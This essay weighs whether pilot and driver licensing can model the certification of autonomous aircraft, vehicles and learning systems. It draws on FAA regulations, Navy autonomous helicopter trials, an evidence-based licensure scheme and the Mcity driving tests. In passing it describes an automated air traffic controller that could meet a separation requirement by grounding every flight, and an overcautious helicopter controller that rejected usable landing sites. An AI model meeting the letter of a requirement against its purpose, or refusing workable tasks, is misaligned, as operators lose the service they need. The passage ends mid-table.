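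The first requirement is medical. The US federal regulation *§ 61.23 Medical certificates* (eCFR) requires an airline captain to hold a first-class medical certificate, which lasts a year if the captain was under 40 at the examination and six months otherwise. A private pilot usually needs only a third-class certificate, which lasts five years for pilots under 40 and two years for older ones. The certificate is evidence that a pilot is physically fit to fly, and it expires sooner when the pilot's health is more likely to change or more passengers depend on it.

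Some pilots of light aircraft may use a driver's licence instead of a medical certificate, unless the FAA has suspended or revoked their latest certificate. Sport pilots who do this must also not know of any medical condition that would make them unsafe to fly. The rule therefore depends partly on pilots judging their own fitness honestly.

Candidates also take a knowledge test on the rules and the theory. The federal regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, have one section on passing grades and another on cheating.

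eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* requires a private pilot of single-engine planes to log at least 40 hours of flying, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. Three hours must be at night, with ten take-offs and landings, and another three on instruments only. One solo trip must cover at least 150 nautical miles. These requirements provide process evidence that the pilot has already dealt with darkness, distance and the loss of an outside view, even if the examiner conducts the test on a clear afternoon near home. Simulators normally count for at most 2.5 of the 40 hours, or five in a course at an approved training centre. Developers of autonomous aircraft would presumably want to do a much larger share of their testing in simulation.

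The practical test, or check ride, provides the main evidence of a candidate's performance. The eCFR's *§ 61.43 Practical tests* requires the candidate to perform set tasks within published standards, show mastery of the aircraft and demonstrate "sound judgment", which the section does not define. A candidate who fails any area of operation fails the whole test.

SAFE, a US society of flight educators, advises examiners to build their questions around a realistic trip. In one example, the candidate is flying to a wedding with parents who are bringing a 50-pound set of dishes as a gift. The examiner chooses which points of knowledge and risk to raise in each task, so the test covers a sample of what the candidate knows, and two candidates may be asked about different points.

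Ratings and limitations define what the pilot may fly and in what conditions. The rules allow some aircraft to fly with either one pilot or two. A candidate may bring a copilot to the test in such an aircraft, but the FAA certificate then carries the limitation "Second in Command Required" until the pilot shows that he or she can fly it alone. The pilot thus has an operating envelope that matches what the examiner saw.

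Pilots also have to keep up their skills. eCFR's *§ 61.56 Flight review* requires at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground with an instructor every 24 months, and the instructor decides which manoeuvres to check. Under eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, a pilot carrying passengers must have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days, and for night flights these must have been at night. A pilot who falls behind on these can still fly alone by day. Instrument flying requires six approaches and some other exercises every six months, and a pilot who has been out of date for more than six months must pass a proficiency check. These privileges lapse even if no one has caught the pilot making a mistake, whereas the FAA suspends a licence when it has found a reason to act.

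A frozen neural network does not lose skill without practice, so a 90-day rule would serve little purpose. Evidence of its performance can still become outdated if its surroundings change. The FAA acknowledges that conditions outside the range considered by a learned system's designers may affect its performance, and would handle this through the continuing safety programme it uses for conventional equipment.

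None of these regulations gives a figure for how likely a pilot who passes is to fly safely afterwards, and such a figure would be hard to obtain. Candidates who fail can't fly as licensed pilots until they pass, so researchers can't compare their later safety records with those of pilots who passed. Serious accidents are also rare for any one pilot, and pilots keep learning after the test. The repeated checks suggest that the FAA does not expect a single pass to remain good evidence for long.

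Even extensive military training does not prevent bad decisions. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, mention several fatal accidents over about 15 years in which naval aviators' decisions led to failed landings at unprepared sites.

### The check-ride argument

Mark Roboff argued for treating machines in a similar way in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion piece from about 2020. Roboff chaired the SAE committee that had begun work on what became the draft standard ED-324. Engineers can't read a neural network the way they read ordinary code, Roboff wrote, but examiners don't wire up a pilot's head to watch the neurons firing either. They would not know what to make of the readings. Schooling and a check ride give them grounds to trust the pilot instead, and Roboff thought that equivalents could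 do the same for a network. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can read a neural network well enough to judge whether it is safe.
2. Nobody can read a pilot's brain either, and authorities license pilots anyway.
3. A pilot's schooling and check ride give good grounds for trusting the pilot.
4. A network's training and tests can give equally good grounds for trusting the network.

Roboff's proposal is more modest than approving a machine on a test flight alone. Its counterpart to ground school is evidence that the training data represent the real world, and its counterpart to the check ride is a set of requirements for testers' simulators and procedures. Evidence about training data is process evidence, so the network's approval would still depend partly on how engineers made it.

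Some engineers don't accept that a neural network is unreadable. Luuk van Dijk, who founded Daedalean, a company that builds visual navigation systems for aircraft, told an industry event that a machine-learning system is "perfectly reproducible and analyzable", according to Aviation Today. He thought the real task was to show that the training and test data represent the randomness of the outside world, and that it would be a big mistake to excuse developers because their systems are non-deterministic. An engineer can copy a network, change one pixel of its input and run it again a million times, which no examiner can do with a pilot. Such experiments don't explain what each weight is for, so testing remains necessary. But they undermine the argument that a check ride is enough for a machine because it is enough for a pilot. Examiners ignore a pilot's neurons because the readings would be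 useless to them, whereas some measurements of a network are useful.

Authorities license pilots without examining their brains, but they already know a great deal about people. For instance, they know that people get tired and that pilots can lose their sense of balance in cloud, and they can train and test for these weaknesses. The FAA warns that a machine's modes and malfunctions are "notably different" from a person's, even when the machine automates a task that a person could do. A test designed around human weaknesses could therefore miss important weaknesses in a neural network.

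How much trust a passed check ride justifies also depends on what happens when the pilot makes a mistake. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that engineers have spent a century designing critical systems to accommodate people as fallible components. In an airliner, a second pilot or an air traffic controller may catch an error before it does harm, so a check ride only has to show that a pilot is good enough to work with those safeguards. If software replaces both pilots, the same test result is weaker evidence that the flight will be safe.

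The hardest premise to defend is that tests can reveal as much about a network as they do about a pilot, because examiners rely heavily on what they can assume about a human candidate.

### What examiners take for granted

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) suggest basing requirements for machines on human licensing, by starting from the qualities that a licence assesses in people and working out how to assess each one in software. Simulation could test the fine adjustments needed for a landing. A written test on the rules would reveal less about a program than about a person, because a program could memorise the answers without being able to apply them, while people have limited memories and must work some answers out. For software, Fisher and colleagues would instead use scenarios in which the system has to act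 on its knowledge of the rules, or formal proofs that certain properties always hold.

They also want to test whether a system gets its priorities right. Suppose a drone is about to crash and the only unpopulated ground nearby lies behind a geofence, a virtual boundary that it must not cross. A sensible operator would tell air traffic control, cross the boundary and crash there. A system that stayed within the geofence and crashed on a crowded street would have put the boundary rule ahead of people's safety.

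The harder problem is what human licensing does not test at all. Fisher and colleagues list several things that examiners simply presume:

- Everyday knowledge, such as that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts.
- Bodily senses that can detect trouble from a vibration or sound, which simulators and ground tests may not reproduce.
- Enough life experience to recognise that a noise is bad without ever having heard it before.
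- Ordinary human values, including a wish to stay alive and not to hurt other people.

Fisher and colleagues note that system requirements assume a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally but never specify what that means. Regulators rarely write this down because they have never needed to. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic control system that is required to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. It could meet the requirement perfectly by grounding every flight. Nobody would think to warn a human controller against that, so the people writing requirements for a machine could easily fail to rule it out.

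Fisher and colleagues suggest that regulators need not worry, as they might with a human pilot, about software being aggressive, impulsive or too proud to accept criticism of its flying.

Writing down the hidden assumptions would turn many of them into requirements that testers can check, but it would not settle the objection, because common sense matters most in situations that nobody has thought to list. Human abilities also tend to occur together. A candidate who plans a sensible trip with two passengers and a heavy box of dishes will almost certainly know that smoke in the cabin is serious, so the examiner need not ask. With a machine, the examiner would need separate evidence that the abilities tested predict the untested ones. The same problem complicates driving tests designed for machines.

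An examiner can also ask candidates why they did something. A car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding up is the only way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues argue that certification sometimes has to distinguish these cases, although the car's speed is the same in both. With software, testers can reliably tell the two cases apart only if engineers have built the decision-making in a form that shows its reasons.

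### A helicopter that met its contract

The US Navy's practice illustrates how approving an aircraft differs from approving a pilot. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a naval officer's doctoral dissertation, describes clearing an aircraft as a process of reducing engineering risk and qualifying a military pilot as largely "a trust process".

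Specialists at Naval Air Systems Command review evidence about an aircraft in their own technical areas, and officials combine the reviews into a flight clearance. The clearance certifies that the aircraft can do its mission safely when flown by a qualified pilot, so removing the pilot removes one of the assumptions behind the clearance.

A helicopter pilot who wants to become an aircraft commander joins a squadron for about three years. The pilot completes a syllabus, gains enough flight experience and passes an oral board. The syllabus includes 17 exercises, totalling 36 flight hours, that teach pilots to land at unprepared sites. The commanding officer must then decide whether to trust the pilot's judgement when something unexpected happens. Costello and Xu observe that any pilot can complete a simple mission when everything goes as planned.

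Costello and Xu tried to write down part of an aircraft commander's judgement. Navy crews choose a landing site by checking its size, slope, wind and elevation, the escape route, and the power available. Costello and Xu turned these checks into a specification, analysed it with theorem-proving software, and derived a protocol that an autonomous controller could follow. Four senior officers who qualify aircraft commanders agreed that the protocol modelled a commander's behaviour adequately if its assumptions were valid. But Costello and Xu acknowledge that some of a commander's judgement calls are hidden in those assumptions.

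A real system had already flown the same kind of mission. Aurora Flight Sciences had fitted a UH-1 helicopter with an autonomous controller for the Office of Naval Research, to demonstrate how a helicopter without a pilot might resupply Marines. The system used laser scanning to map possible landing sites. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell (a test pilot at Aurora) and Xu, evaluates the records of 21 flights between December 2017 and May 2018 by the Navy's usual test methods. A safety pilot was on board every flight, ready to take over.

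The researchers treated six flights at Quantico, Virginia, as developmental testing, which establishes whether a product meets its contract. The test team scripted the flights and placed cases on the ground as obstacles. The controller had to find a clear site with a slope of less than three degrees, half the helicopter's limit. On some approaches, someone drove a golf cart into the landing area, and the helicopter had to break off and fly an escape route. To pass, the controller had to make 25 autonomous landings, with none aborted by the safety pilot because it had broken a requirement. The controller made 33 landings and met every condition.

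In the scripted flights, the controller also stopped looking for a better landing site once it had found an acceptable one, a weakness that the pass mark did not measure. It chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. On one flight, the safety pilot took over to land nearer to senior officers who were waiting to see the helicopter and about whom the controller had no information.

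The next 15 flights took place at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps base in the California desert. The researchers treated these as operational testing, which checks whether a product is suitable for its mission. Marines chose the landing zones, and the standard was now whether the safety pilot agreed with the controller's decisions. Costello and colleagues report 46 autonomous landings, although their flight-by-flight table adds up to 47. They had been particularly worried about "brownout", when dust thrown up by the rotor hides the ground, but one landing in a full brownout went well.

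Ordinary desert objects caused more trouble than the dust. The software treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, including small shrubs and tumbleweeds that the rotor's downwash would have blown away. On the first desert flight, it accepted only two of the four landing zones it evaluated. At a dirt runway, Marines had followed their standard procedure and marked the landing spot with sandbags. The controller classed the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot, so the safety pilot landed by hand. The safety pilot also had to land by hand on a water delivery to Marines, because the site they had chosen had too much vegetation for the software.

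Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior officers who qualify aircraft commanders. The officers all agreed that the system did not meet their threshold for making the decisions of a qualified pilot. The researchers concluded that it was unsuitable for the mission and that Naval Air Systems Command would not clear it.

This partly supports the objection about assumed competence. Nobody had programmed the controller to interpret sandbags on a runway, because no human pilot would need to be told what they mean. But none of its decisions would have created an unsafe condition. It failed because it was too cautious to be useful, and much of that caution came from the large safety margins in its requirements. An authority concerned only with safety might have licensed it for cleared sites and excluded the desert from its operating envelope. The system was also a 2017 demonstrator that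 followed programmed rules, so its failures are poor evidence of what current AI can do. The more lasting result is that 33 successful landings under scripted conditions did not predict how well the controller would perform once Marines chose the sites.

### One flaw in a thousand cockpits

When an examination misses a weakness, the consequences are different if every candidate is a copy. Suppose an examination misses a dangerous weakness in one of every hundred candidates it passes. Among 1,000 licensed pilots, about ten would have such a weakness, and probably not the same one. With 1,000 copies of one network, there is a 99% chance that none has a missed weakness and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten in both cases, but pilots with different weaknesses are unlikely to fail together. Copies that share a weakness could all fail on the same day if the unusual weather that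 triggers it reached many airports.

Lohn points out that, whatever the machine, diversity among its human operators gives some protection against a failure of the whole fleet. Pilots may learn from the same manuals and make the same mistakes, but they still differ far more than copies of a program do.

Lohn also gives the best reply, which is that testing every human operator in depth is impractical, whereas a single design can be tested that thoroughly. A thousand private pilots must log at least 40,000 hours in total to qualify, and each hour is evidence about only one person. If a developer spent 40,000 hours testing one network, every hour would be evidence about all of its copies. Testers could also put the network in emergencies that would be too dangerous for a student.

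The reply works only if the tests include the conditions that expose the flaw. If nobody tests the network on a snow-covered runway, another 10,000 hours of summer testing will not help. Lohn concluded in 2020 that software standards suited AI better than operator licensing, because of both the risk of fleet-wide failure and the opportunity for deep testing, but that licensing was a promising direction for research.

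Copying also makes suspension harder to use. The FAA can suspend one pilot who performs badly while everyone else continues to fly, but a fault in one copy of a network is probably in all the others, so suspending the design could ground an entire fleet. The authority would therefore be under considerable pressure to wait for more evidence. Engineers could correct the fault in every copy with a single update, but the update would need re-licensing because it could introduce a new fault just as widely.

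### Who answers for the machine

Pilots who fly recklessly can lose their licence, career or life. A network has none of these to lose, so licensing the network itself would not hold anyone responsible.

"Avoid Personification" is a guiding principle of the FAA's 2024 roadmap. The FAA wants the industry to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". People who think of AI as a colleague may become unclear about who is responsible for safe operation, expect AI to malfunction the way a person does, or imagine that a pilot could reason with it. In the FAA's terms, AI can therefore perform the functions of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot. The roadmap also avoids mentioning trust in AI. When it appeared, The Air Current described the FAA as joining an emerging industry consensus.

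The FAA's principle conflicts with a licence that treats the machine as the responsible party, but not with the kind of evidence a check ride provides, because who is accountable for a network is a separate question from how well it flies.

One solution is for a company to hold the licence. Under the FAA's roadmap, the designer and maintainer of an AI system are already accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. Aviation authorities already certify airlines as well as licensing pilots, and some laws on self-driving vehicles name a responsible company. An authority could fine the company or withdraw its permission to operate, as it can with an airline.

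A company isn't a complete substitute for a pilot. It is not on board, so it lacks the immediate interest in survival that examiners assume a pilot has. The engineers who built the system may have left by the time it fails. The company can also change the product without renaming it, so the licence would have to specify both the exact software version that passed and the company responsible for it.

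## Evidence-based licensure, a scheme for adaptive systems

A licence tied to one exact software version can work for a frozen network, but a system that learns in service has a new version after every update to its parameters. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed a scheme meant to cover both kinds of system. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US Department of Defense, and wrote the paper for the Air Force Research Laboratory. They compared their licence to a driver's licence, which allows a person to drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes but does not guarantee that the person will never crash.

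The laboratory called the project "Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure of Autonomous Systems". A Pentagon research community on autonomy was already advocating the idea. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), that community's working group on testing argued that engineers could not realistically test every state and input of a highly autonomous system. It also complained that arguments for a system's safety were mostly manual and subjective, and often could not be reused. A pedigree would help because engineers would collect evidence from the start of development and keep it with the system.

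### Claims and oracles

The scheme starts with dependability claims, which state how the system should behave and the conditions in which this must hold. A high-level claim might be that a drone will not crash into obstacles, and a supporting lower-level claim might be that it can detect buildings in flight. Tate and colleagues use "dependability" broadly, to include reliability, security and mission success as well as safety. They note that any such claim can be split into what must never happen and what must eventually happen. Without the second part, an automated air traffic controller could meet a claim about keeping aircraft apart by grounding every flight.

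Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) sketch the requirements for a hypothetical self-driving truck in a companion volume. Stopping within a set distance of a red light is a pass-or-fail requirement. The truck must also arrive on time, which testers measure as the gap between predicted and actual arrival. Other requirements limit where and when anyone may use the truck. For example, it must stay on federal and state roads or inside terminals, and the pressure in every tyre must be between 50 and 60 psi. The truck's decisions have their own requirements, so deciding to stop at a stop sign is separate from braking in time.

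Testers then need a normative oracle for each requirement, an independent standard for judging what the system did. Tate and colleagues loosely describe its parts as an answer key, a grader and a score. Suppose a drone should stay within 3% of its target airspeed. The answer key is the permitted range, 97 to 103 knots for a target of 100. The grader is a program that compares the recorded airspeed with that range, and the score might be the share of the flight the drone spent inside it.

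An oracle can also judge an action after the fact, without anyone knowing the best action in advance. For example, a tester may not know how to choose a good route through rough ground but can easily see that a vehicle has got stuck. Similarly, testers of the self-tuning flight controller could not work out how far the elevator should move after an hour of learning, but they could score whether the aircraft followed the pilot's command. The score covers only the learned settings that come up during the test, so the controller's enormous number of possible settings remains a problem.

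Oracles are easiest to write for small engineering details, such as the voltage on a circuit, and for the outcome of a whole mission, such as whether a car had an accident. According to the companion volume, the behaviour between these levels is the hardest to score and the most useful as evidence. For a driverless car, this includes whether it waits too long at a stop sign, turns left too often at busy times or brakes in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable. Some of the oracles for this behaviour may have to be human experts.

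Oracles can also score the learning itself. The numerical weights in a learning algorithm should settle over time, so an oracle could lower a system's score if its weights keep oscillating, even if all its choices so far have been reasonable.

### The Boeing 787's unwatched check

An oracle is useful only while it stays independent of the system it evaluates. Tate and colleagues illustrate this with a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. The equipment sends data in packets, and an oracle scored whether the packet boundaries were correctly aligned. Developers then built this check into the routine that handled misaligned packets.

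Nobody set a standard for how well the new routine should work or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Testers had used the check to find errors, but once it was part of the product, the product could handle those errors without anyone counting them.

Tate and colleagues accept building oracles into a product, because a check that worked well in testing can make a good run-time monitor. But they insist that developers then write a new standard for the enlarged system and find a new way to test it from outside. The 787's equipment was not a learning system, and the paper gives no figures for the fault. The same mistake could be worse in a system that learns, because the number of hidden errors could grow after testing ends.

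### From the testbed to a first licence

Testing begins in a virtual testbed, where the system's real code runs in a simulated environment that can include commanders, other vehicles and adversaries. Engineers can replace unfinished modules with ideal behaviour taken from the oracles. For example, they could test a drone's route planner with perfect obstacle detection and then connect the real detector. If the drone starts hitting buildings only after the change, the detector or its connection to the planner is probably at fault. Engineers later run the same code on physical hardware.

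The results become evidence in a dependability case, which needs an explicit argument linking them to the claim. Five hundred flights without a collision are weak evidence of safety over cities if all of them took place over open fields. Tate and colleagues would like the argument to produce a numerical degree of confidence, but they give no method for calculating one.

The system's history counts as well as its final score. If developers fix a fault and the relevant oracle stops reporting it, without other oracles starting to report new faults, the developers probably understand why their system behaves as it does. Repeated fixes that fail or cause new faults suggest that they do not. The companion volume also gives particular weight to good behaviour in conditions new to the system, much as an examiner might be impressed by a student pilot who handles a surprise well.

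The authority then licenses the system for the tasks and conditions in which confidence is highest. Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route to a target. Strong wind pushes it off its path and makes its speed estimates less accurate, which is most dangerous near trees, buildings and power lines. Its first licence might therefore cover only light wind over flat ground. Later licences might add either stronger wind or obstacles, but not both, and the last would allow general use.

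The drone could earn both intermediate licences and still be unsafe in the conditions the final one covers. Suppose, for illustration, that it strays up to 2 metres from its path in light wind and up to 12 metres in strong wind, and that its route planner keeps the path 5 metres from any obstacle. It can pass trees safely in light wind, and it has nothing to hit when it flies over flat ground in strong wind. But it could hit a tree in strong wind, even though it had passed the separate tests for wind and for obstacles. Engineers could widen the gap to 15 metres, but they would then have to show that the drone could still find a useful route.

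A licence can also depend on how much a person is involved. An authority might license a drone to fly under close human control before it licenses the drone to fly alone, because the two need different evidence. But partial autonomy is not always an easy first step. According to the companion volume, the arrangements between these two extremes have the most complicated interactions to test. A remotely controlled machine mostly follows orders and a fully autonomous one mostly works alone, but a machine that works closely with a person has to ask for help, offer information or take over at the right time.

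### Widening the licence and renewing it

A system can enter service once its licence covers enough to be useful. Designers who eventually want a drone to fly day and night in all weather might start with daytime photography in fair weather and light wind. Data from those flights then count towards a wider licence, alongside continued testing. Tate and colleagues conclude that developmental testing never really ends. Maryland's rules for new drivers, described in the companion volume, are based on a similar idea. For the first 151 days, new drivers may not carry most passengers under 18 unless a qualified supervising driver is with them.

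Experience in service is limited evidence for a wider licence. A drone licensed to fly only in light wind will collect much data about light wind but almost none about storms. Its record can show that the existing licence was justified and may reveal faults that would matter in other conditions, but someone still has to test the drone in stronger wind before the authority can extend the licence.

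When a system has learned something new, testers check whether its earlier dependability cases still hold. They might do this at regular intervals, after particular events, or both. The authority may then widen or narrow the licence, or change its limits. If the range has narrowed, engineers may be able to restore the system's original settings. Tate and colleagues also suggest that a monitor could detect a growing mismatch between the system's decisions and the oracles, and trigger a recall of that unit.

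Recalling individual units makes more sense for learning systems than for frozen ones, because one copy may learn a fault that the others lack. But for the same reason, a test of one copy does not cover the rest. Testing each of 100 drones every three months would mean 400 re-licensing decisions a year.

The companion volume suggests that licences should usually limit how much a system may learn and where it may apply what it has learned. Developers can first test the system with learning switched off to get a baseline for its performance. Once they switch learning on, they also have to consider that an adversary could train the system into a bad habit when little is at stake and exploit it later, when much more is. Testing the system as delivered could not detect this habit because the system would not have learned it yet.

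### Several ways to hit a tree

The scheme relies on good performance and also on evidence about how a system was made and how it reaches its decisions. This evidence can include the developer's track record, the development method, the earlier use of individual modules and mathematical proof that a design has certain properties.

In the companion volume's appendix on formal methods, James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki favour proof for its coverage but acknowledge that it is often impractical, even for small autonomous systems. Even when proof is practical, a proof about the code may be too narrow. Engineers might prove that a robot's software correctly implements its route-planning algorithm and still not know whether the algorithm finds good routes.

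The plan for the hypothetical truck therefore uses different methods for different parts. Engineers would use theorem proving to show that the route planner cannot deadlock, emulation and laboratory tests to check stop-sign detection, and ordinary product testing for the tyre-pressure sensors.

Testers would also record what happens inside the system when it makes a decision. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, lists five possible explanations for a vehicle hitting a tree:

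- It did not see the tree.
- It saw something but did not recognise it as a tree.
- It recognised the tree but did not understand that it could not drive through it.
- It understood this but planned the wrong path.
- It hit the tree deliberately, to avoid something worse.

All five produce the same crash, but they call for different responses. A better camera might solve the first problem but would not help with the fourth. In the last case, the vehicle may have made the right choice, and changing its behavior could make it more dangerous. Records of the vehicle's reasoning can also show when it succeeded by luck, as when it misses a tree only because it was turning to avoid a shadow.

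Tate hopes that certifiers could then trust a system in untested situations, because it consistently acts "for the right reasons". Whether a system that already behaves well also needs good reasons depends partly on what trust requires. In practice, knowing a system's reasons can help testers predict its behaviour in cases they have not tried. This could partly answer the objection that examiners know too little about machines to generalise from a short test.

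It is much clearer how this would work for a system with separate modules for vision, mapping and planning, because engineers could inspect what each module passed to the next and find where the mistake began. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands might have no identifiable step that "recognises" a tree, so testers would have to infer why it made a mistake by other means.

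### What the scheme still lacks

The drone and the truck are hypothetical, and neither of the 2016 volumes describes a system that has gone through the whole scheme. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could not support putting learning systems into service, and that they do not know how difficult some of the remaining work will be.

One gap lies between requirements and oracles, because people usually write requirements in ordinary language that is rarely complete or precise enough for engineers to turn into tests automatically. Even a precise oracle covers only what its designers thought to include. When the Navy's autonomous helicopter refused to land at the Marines' sandbags, an oracle that penalised landing on obstructions would have passed it, but one that scored whether it landed where the Marines wanted would have exposed the problem.

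Tate and colleagues also lack a way to combine licences for individual modules into a licence for the whole system. At most, the system's licence can cover the conditions that all its modules' licences share. In one of the companion volume's examples, a truck's location software works in many environments and its route planner can handle rough ground, but its drivetrain needs smooth tarmac, so the truck must stay on smooth tarmac.

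Staying within that overlap is still not enough, because a system can fail even when none of its modules does. The companion volume describes a delivery drone with one licensed module that works out its location and another that follows roads and avoids fixed obstacles. The drone could hit a moving car while both modules worked as licensed. Adding up the modules' failure rates would miss this accident. If each module fails on one flight in a thousand, the system fails on at most two in a thousand, but only if it never fails unless a module does.

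Each change takes what Tate and colleagues call a "double effort", because engineers have to make the change and then re-license the result. Process-based certification already imposes a similar burden. A good map of how the modules depend on one another could reduce the work. In the truck example, one module detects cars at 200 metres, another needs that information at 150 metres to track them, and a third needs it at 190 metres to identify through traffic. If an update reduced the detection range to 180 metres, that would still be enough for the tracker but not for the third module. Engineers could then concentrate their new tests on that module and whatever depended on it.

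The oracles and the testbed can contain mistakes too. If the people who write an oracle share a false belief with the people who write the software, the oracle will not detect the resulting error. An oracle built on the designers' assumption about roll rates would have passed the instrument reset on American Airlines Flight 903. Tate and colleagues expect checking the testbed to be difficult and recommend building parts that several projects can reuse. This would spread the cost, but a mistake in a shared part would carry over to every project that used it.

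### What the Pentagon took up

Later US military guidance contains much of the scheme, mostly under other names. David Sparrow, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, spoke at a DAU webinar on testing AI, *DTE&A’s Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025). He personally connects the paper to the department's later work, although other engineers could have reached similar ideas independently.

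The drone's series of licences most closely matches "task-based certification", which appears in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers judge whether a system can perform the tasks its mission requires, instead of checking off individual requirements. They can approve it for limited operations, add tasks as it improves, and withhold approval for any task on which it has not proved trustworthy. The department compares this to how human operators gain certifications as they train.

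The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which are much like dependability cases, and continuous testing throughout a system's life, although the Department of Defense acknowledges that its policy does not always support such testing. The guidebook's "cognitive instrumentation" would record a system's perception and reasoning so that testers could tell a coding error from a poor algorithm, a lack of training data or a faulty sensor. The tree example takes the same approach. The department acknowledges that resources for this instrumentation are lacking and that it may not make AI components understandable.

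Another recommended method is to plot failures and incorrect decisions over time and use the trend to predict when a system will be good enough. The 2016 scheme similarly uses a system's history as evidence. The department cautions that most statistical models for such predictions do not account for changes in the environment. This is a serious limitation for staged licensing, because each wider licence exposes the system to a new environment.

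The guidebook is advisory, and the department acknowledges that its methods may not suit every programme. A programme could therefore adopt task-based certification without the record of the system's reasoning that Tate considered necessary. The guidebook's account of task-based certification also has no direct equivalent of the normative oracle. Testers would use measures such as accuracy, completion time and safety, and could compare the system with human operators, but the department was still developing the tools for that comparison.

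Task-based certification is also no longer tied to learning in service, the problem that led to the 2016 paper. The department lists learning in service among the challenges that assurance cases, continuous testing and cognitive instrumentation help to address, but not among those it lists for task-based certification.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the Department of Defense's binding rules for operational testing. It requires testing to continue after a system enters service, and requires testers to examine any new behaviour that emerges as the system learns. It also addresses a weakness in the 2016 scheme, in which developers who see the same oracle scores throughout a project may tune the system to satisfy those oracles without making it more dependable elsewhere. The companion volume suggests testing learning systems on data they did not see in training, but the manual requires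 a separate set of test data, including unfamiliar examples, that testers never share with the developers.

But the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types. The Department of Defense plans to update it when test procedures for those types mature. The companion volume identifies reinforcement learning as the branch of machine learning most closely related to its adaptive systems, so the binding rules leave out much of what the 2016 scheme was designed to license.

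## Driving tests and check flights for machines

Researchers at the University of Michigan have written a driving test for self-driving cars and published results from it. A Chinese standard will require third-party tests of automated driving systems from July 2027.

### What the examiner would test

In the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle write that most driving tests for people cover eyesight, knowledge of the rules and the motor skills of driving. They proposed testing self-driving cars too, partly because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will not all drive equally well.

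Each part of a driving test is more complicated for a machine. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, compares human drivers with machines in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020). A person's eye test mostly checks whether they have the right glasses, but a car also has to work out what an object is and what it might do next. Knowing the rules includes knowing when to break them. If a truck has broken down on a two-lane road, most drivers will cross the double yellow line when the way is clear instead of waiting hours for a tow.

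In *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test*, Saripalli proposes adding roadworks, vehicles driving the wrong way, and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights to the test. Human test drivers would face the same scenarios over many trials, and a car that did at least as well as they did could be certified. The proposal is modelled on drug trials, which can show that a medicine works even if nobody fully understands why.

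Some driving tests for autonomous cars include items that have no counterpart in a human test. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard for closed-track tests, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle Part 1*, lists familiar skills such as responding to signals and pedestrians, along with tests of how a person takes over from the system and how the car communicates with remote servers.

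Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has proposed adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems in general. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she observes that it is often unclear whether a person or a machine should be in control, such as whether self-driving cars are better than people in various driving scenarios. She argues that the debate about autonomous weapons should focus on "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. An examination that both people and machines took could help show which performs better.

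### Fourteen skills at Mcity

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, is a mock town with traffic lights and roundabouts. Henry Liu, who leads it, has developed a two-part assessment with colleagues. The first part, now called the Behavioral Competency Test, tests basic driving skills. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) called it the Driver Licensing Test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The testers treat the car as a black box and need no access to its software.

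The current method comes from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and it tests each skill in its own scenario. In one scenario, a car in the next lane cuts in front of the car under test. The car cutting in keeps a constant speed, so two numbers define each case: the gap between the cars when the cut-in begins, and the difference in their speeds.

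The team took realistic values for both numbers from 11,701 cut-ins in recorded traffic. It then graded possible cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision. In a medium-risk case, the car has to brake harder than people did in at least 90% of the recorded cut-ins. The testers sample risky cases more densely but leave out those where a crash is unavoidable.

Liu and colleagues also leave out cases so easy that the car has to do almost nothing. This is questionable because they argue that black-box systems can fail in routine driving, citing a finding that over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

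The number of cases depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. A pass on a case with risk *δ* counts for every case within a distance of 1/*δ*, so the riskier the case, the narrower the range of gaps and speeds a pass covers. For cut-ins, the team sets the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero, so its 95% confidence level depends on this assumption as well as on how the car performs. The assumption may be wrong for a neural network, whose behaviour can change abruptly between similar inputs.

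In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They tested 14 skills related to types of crash that made up 63.3% of all crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. They ran each case three times, and a collision in any run meant failing both the skill and the whole test. Autoware passed six skills, two of which are in the table.

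| Skill | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
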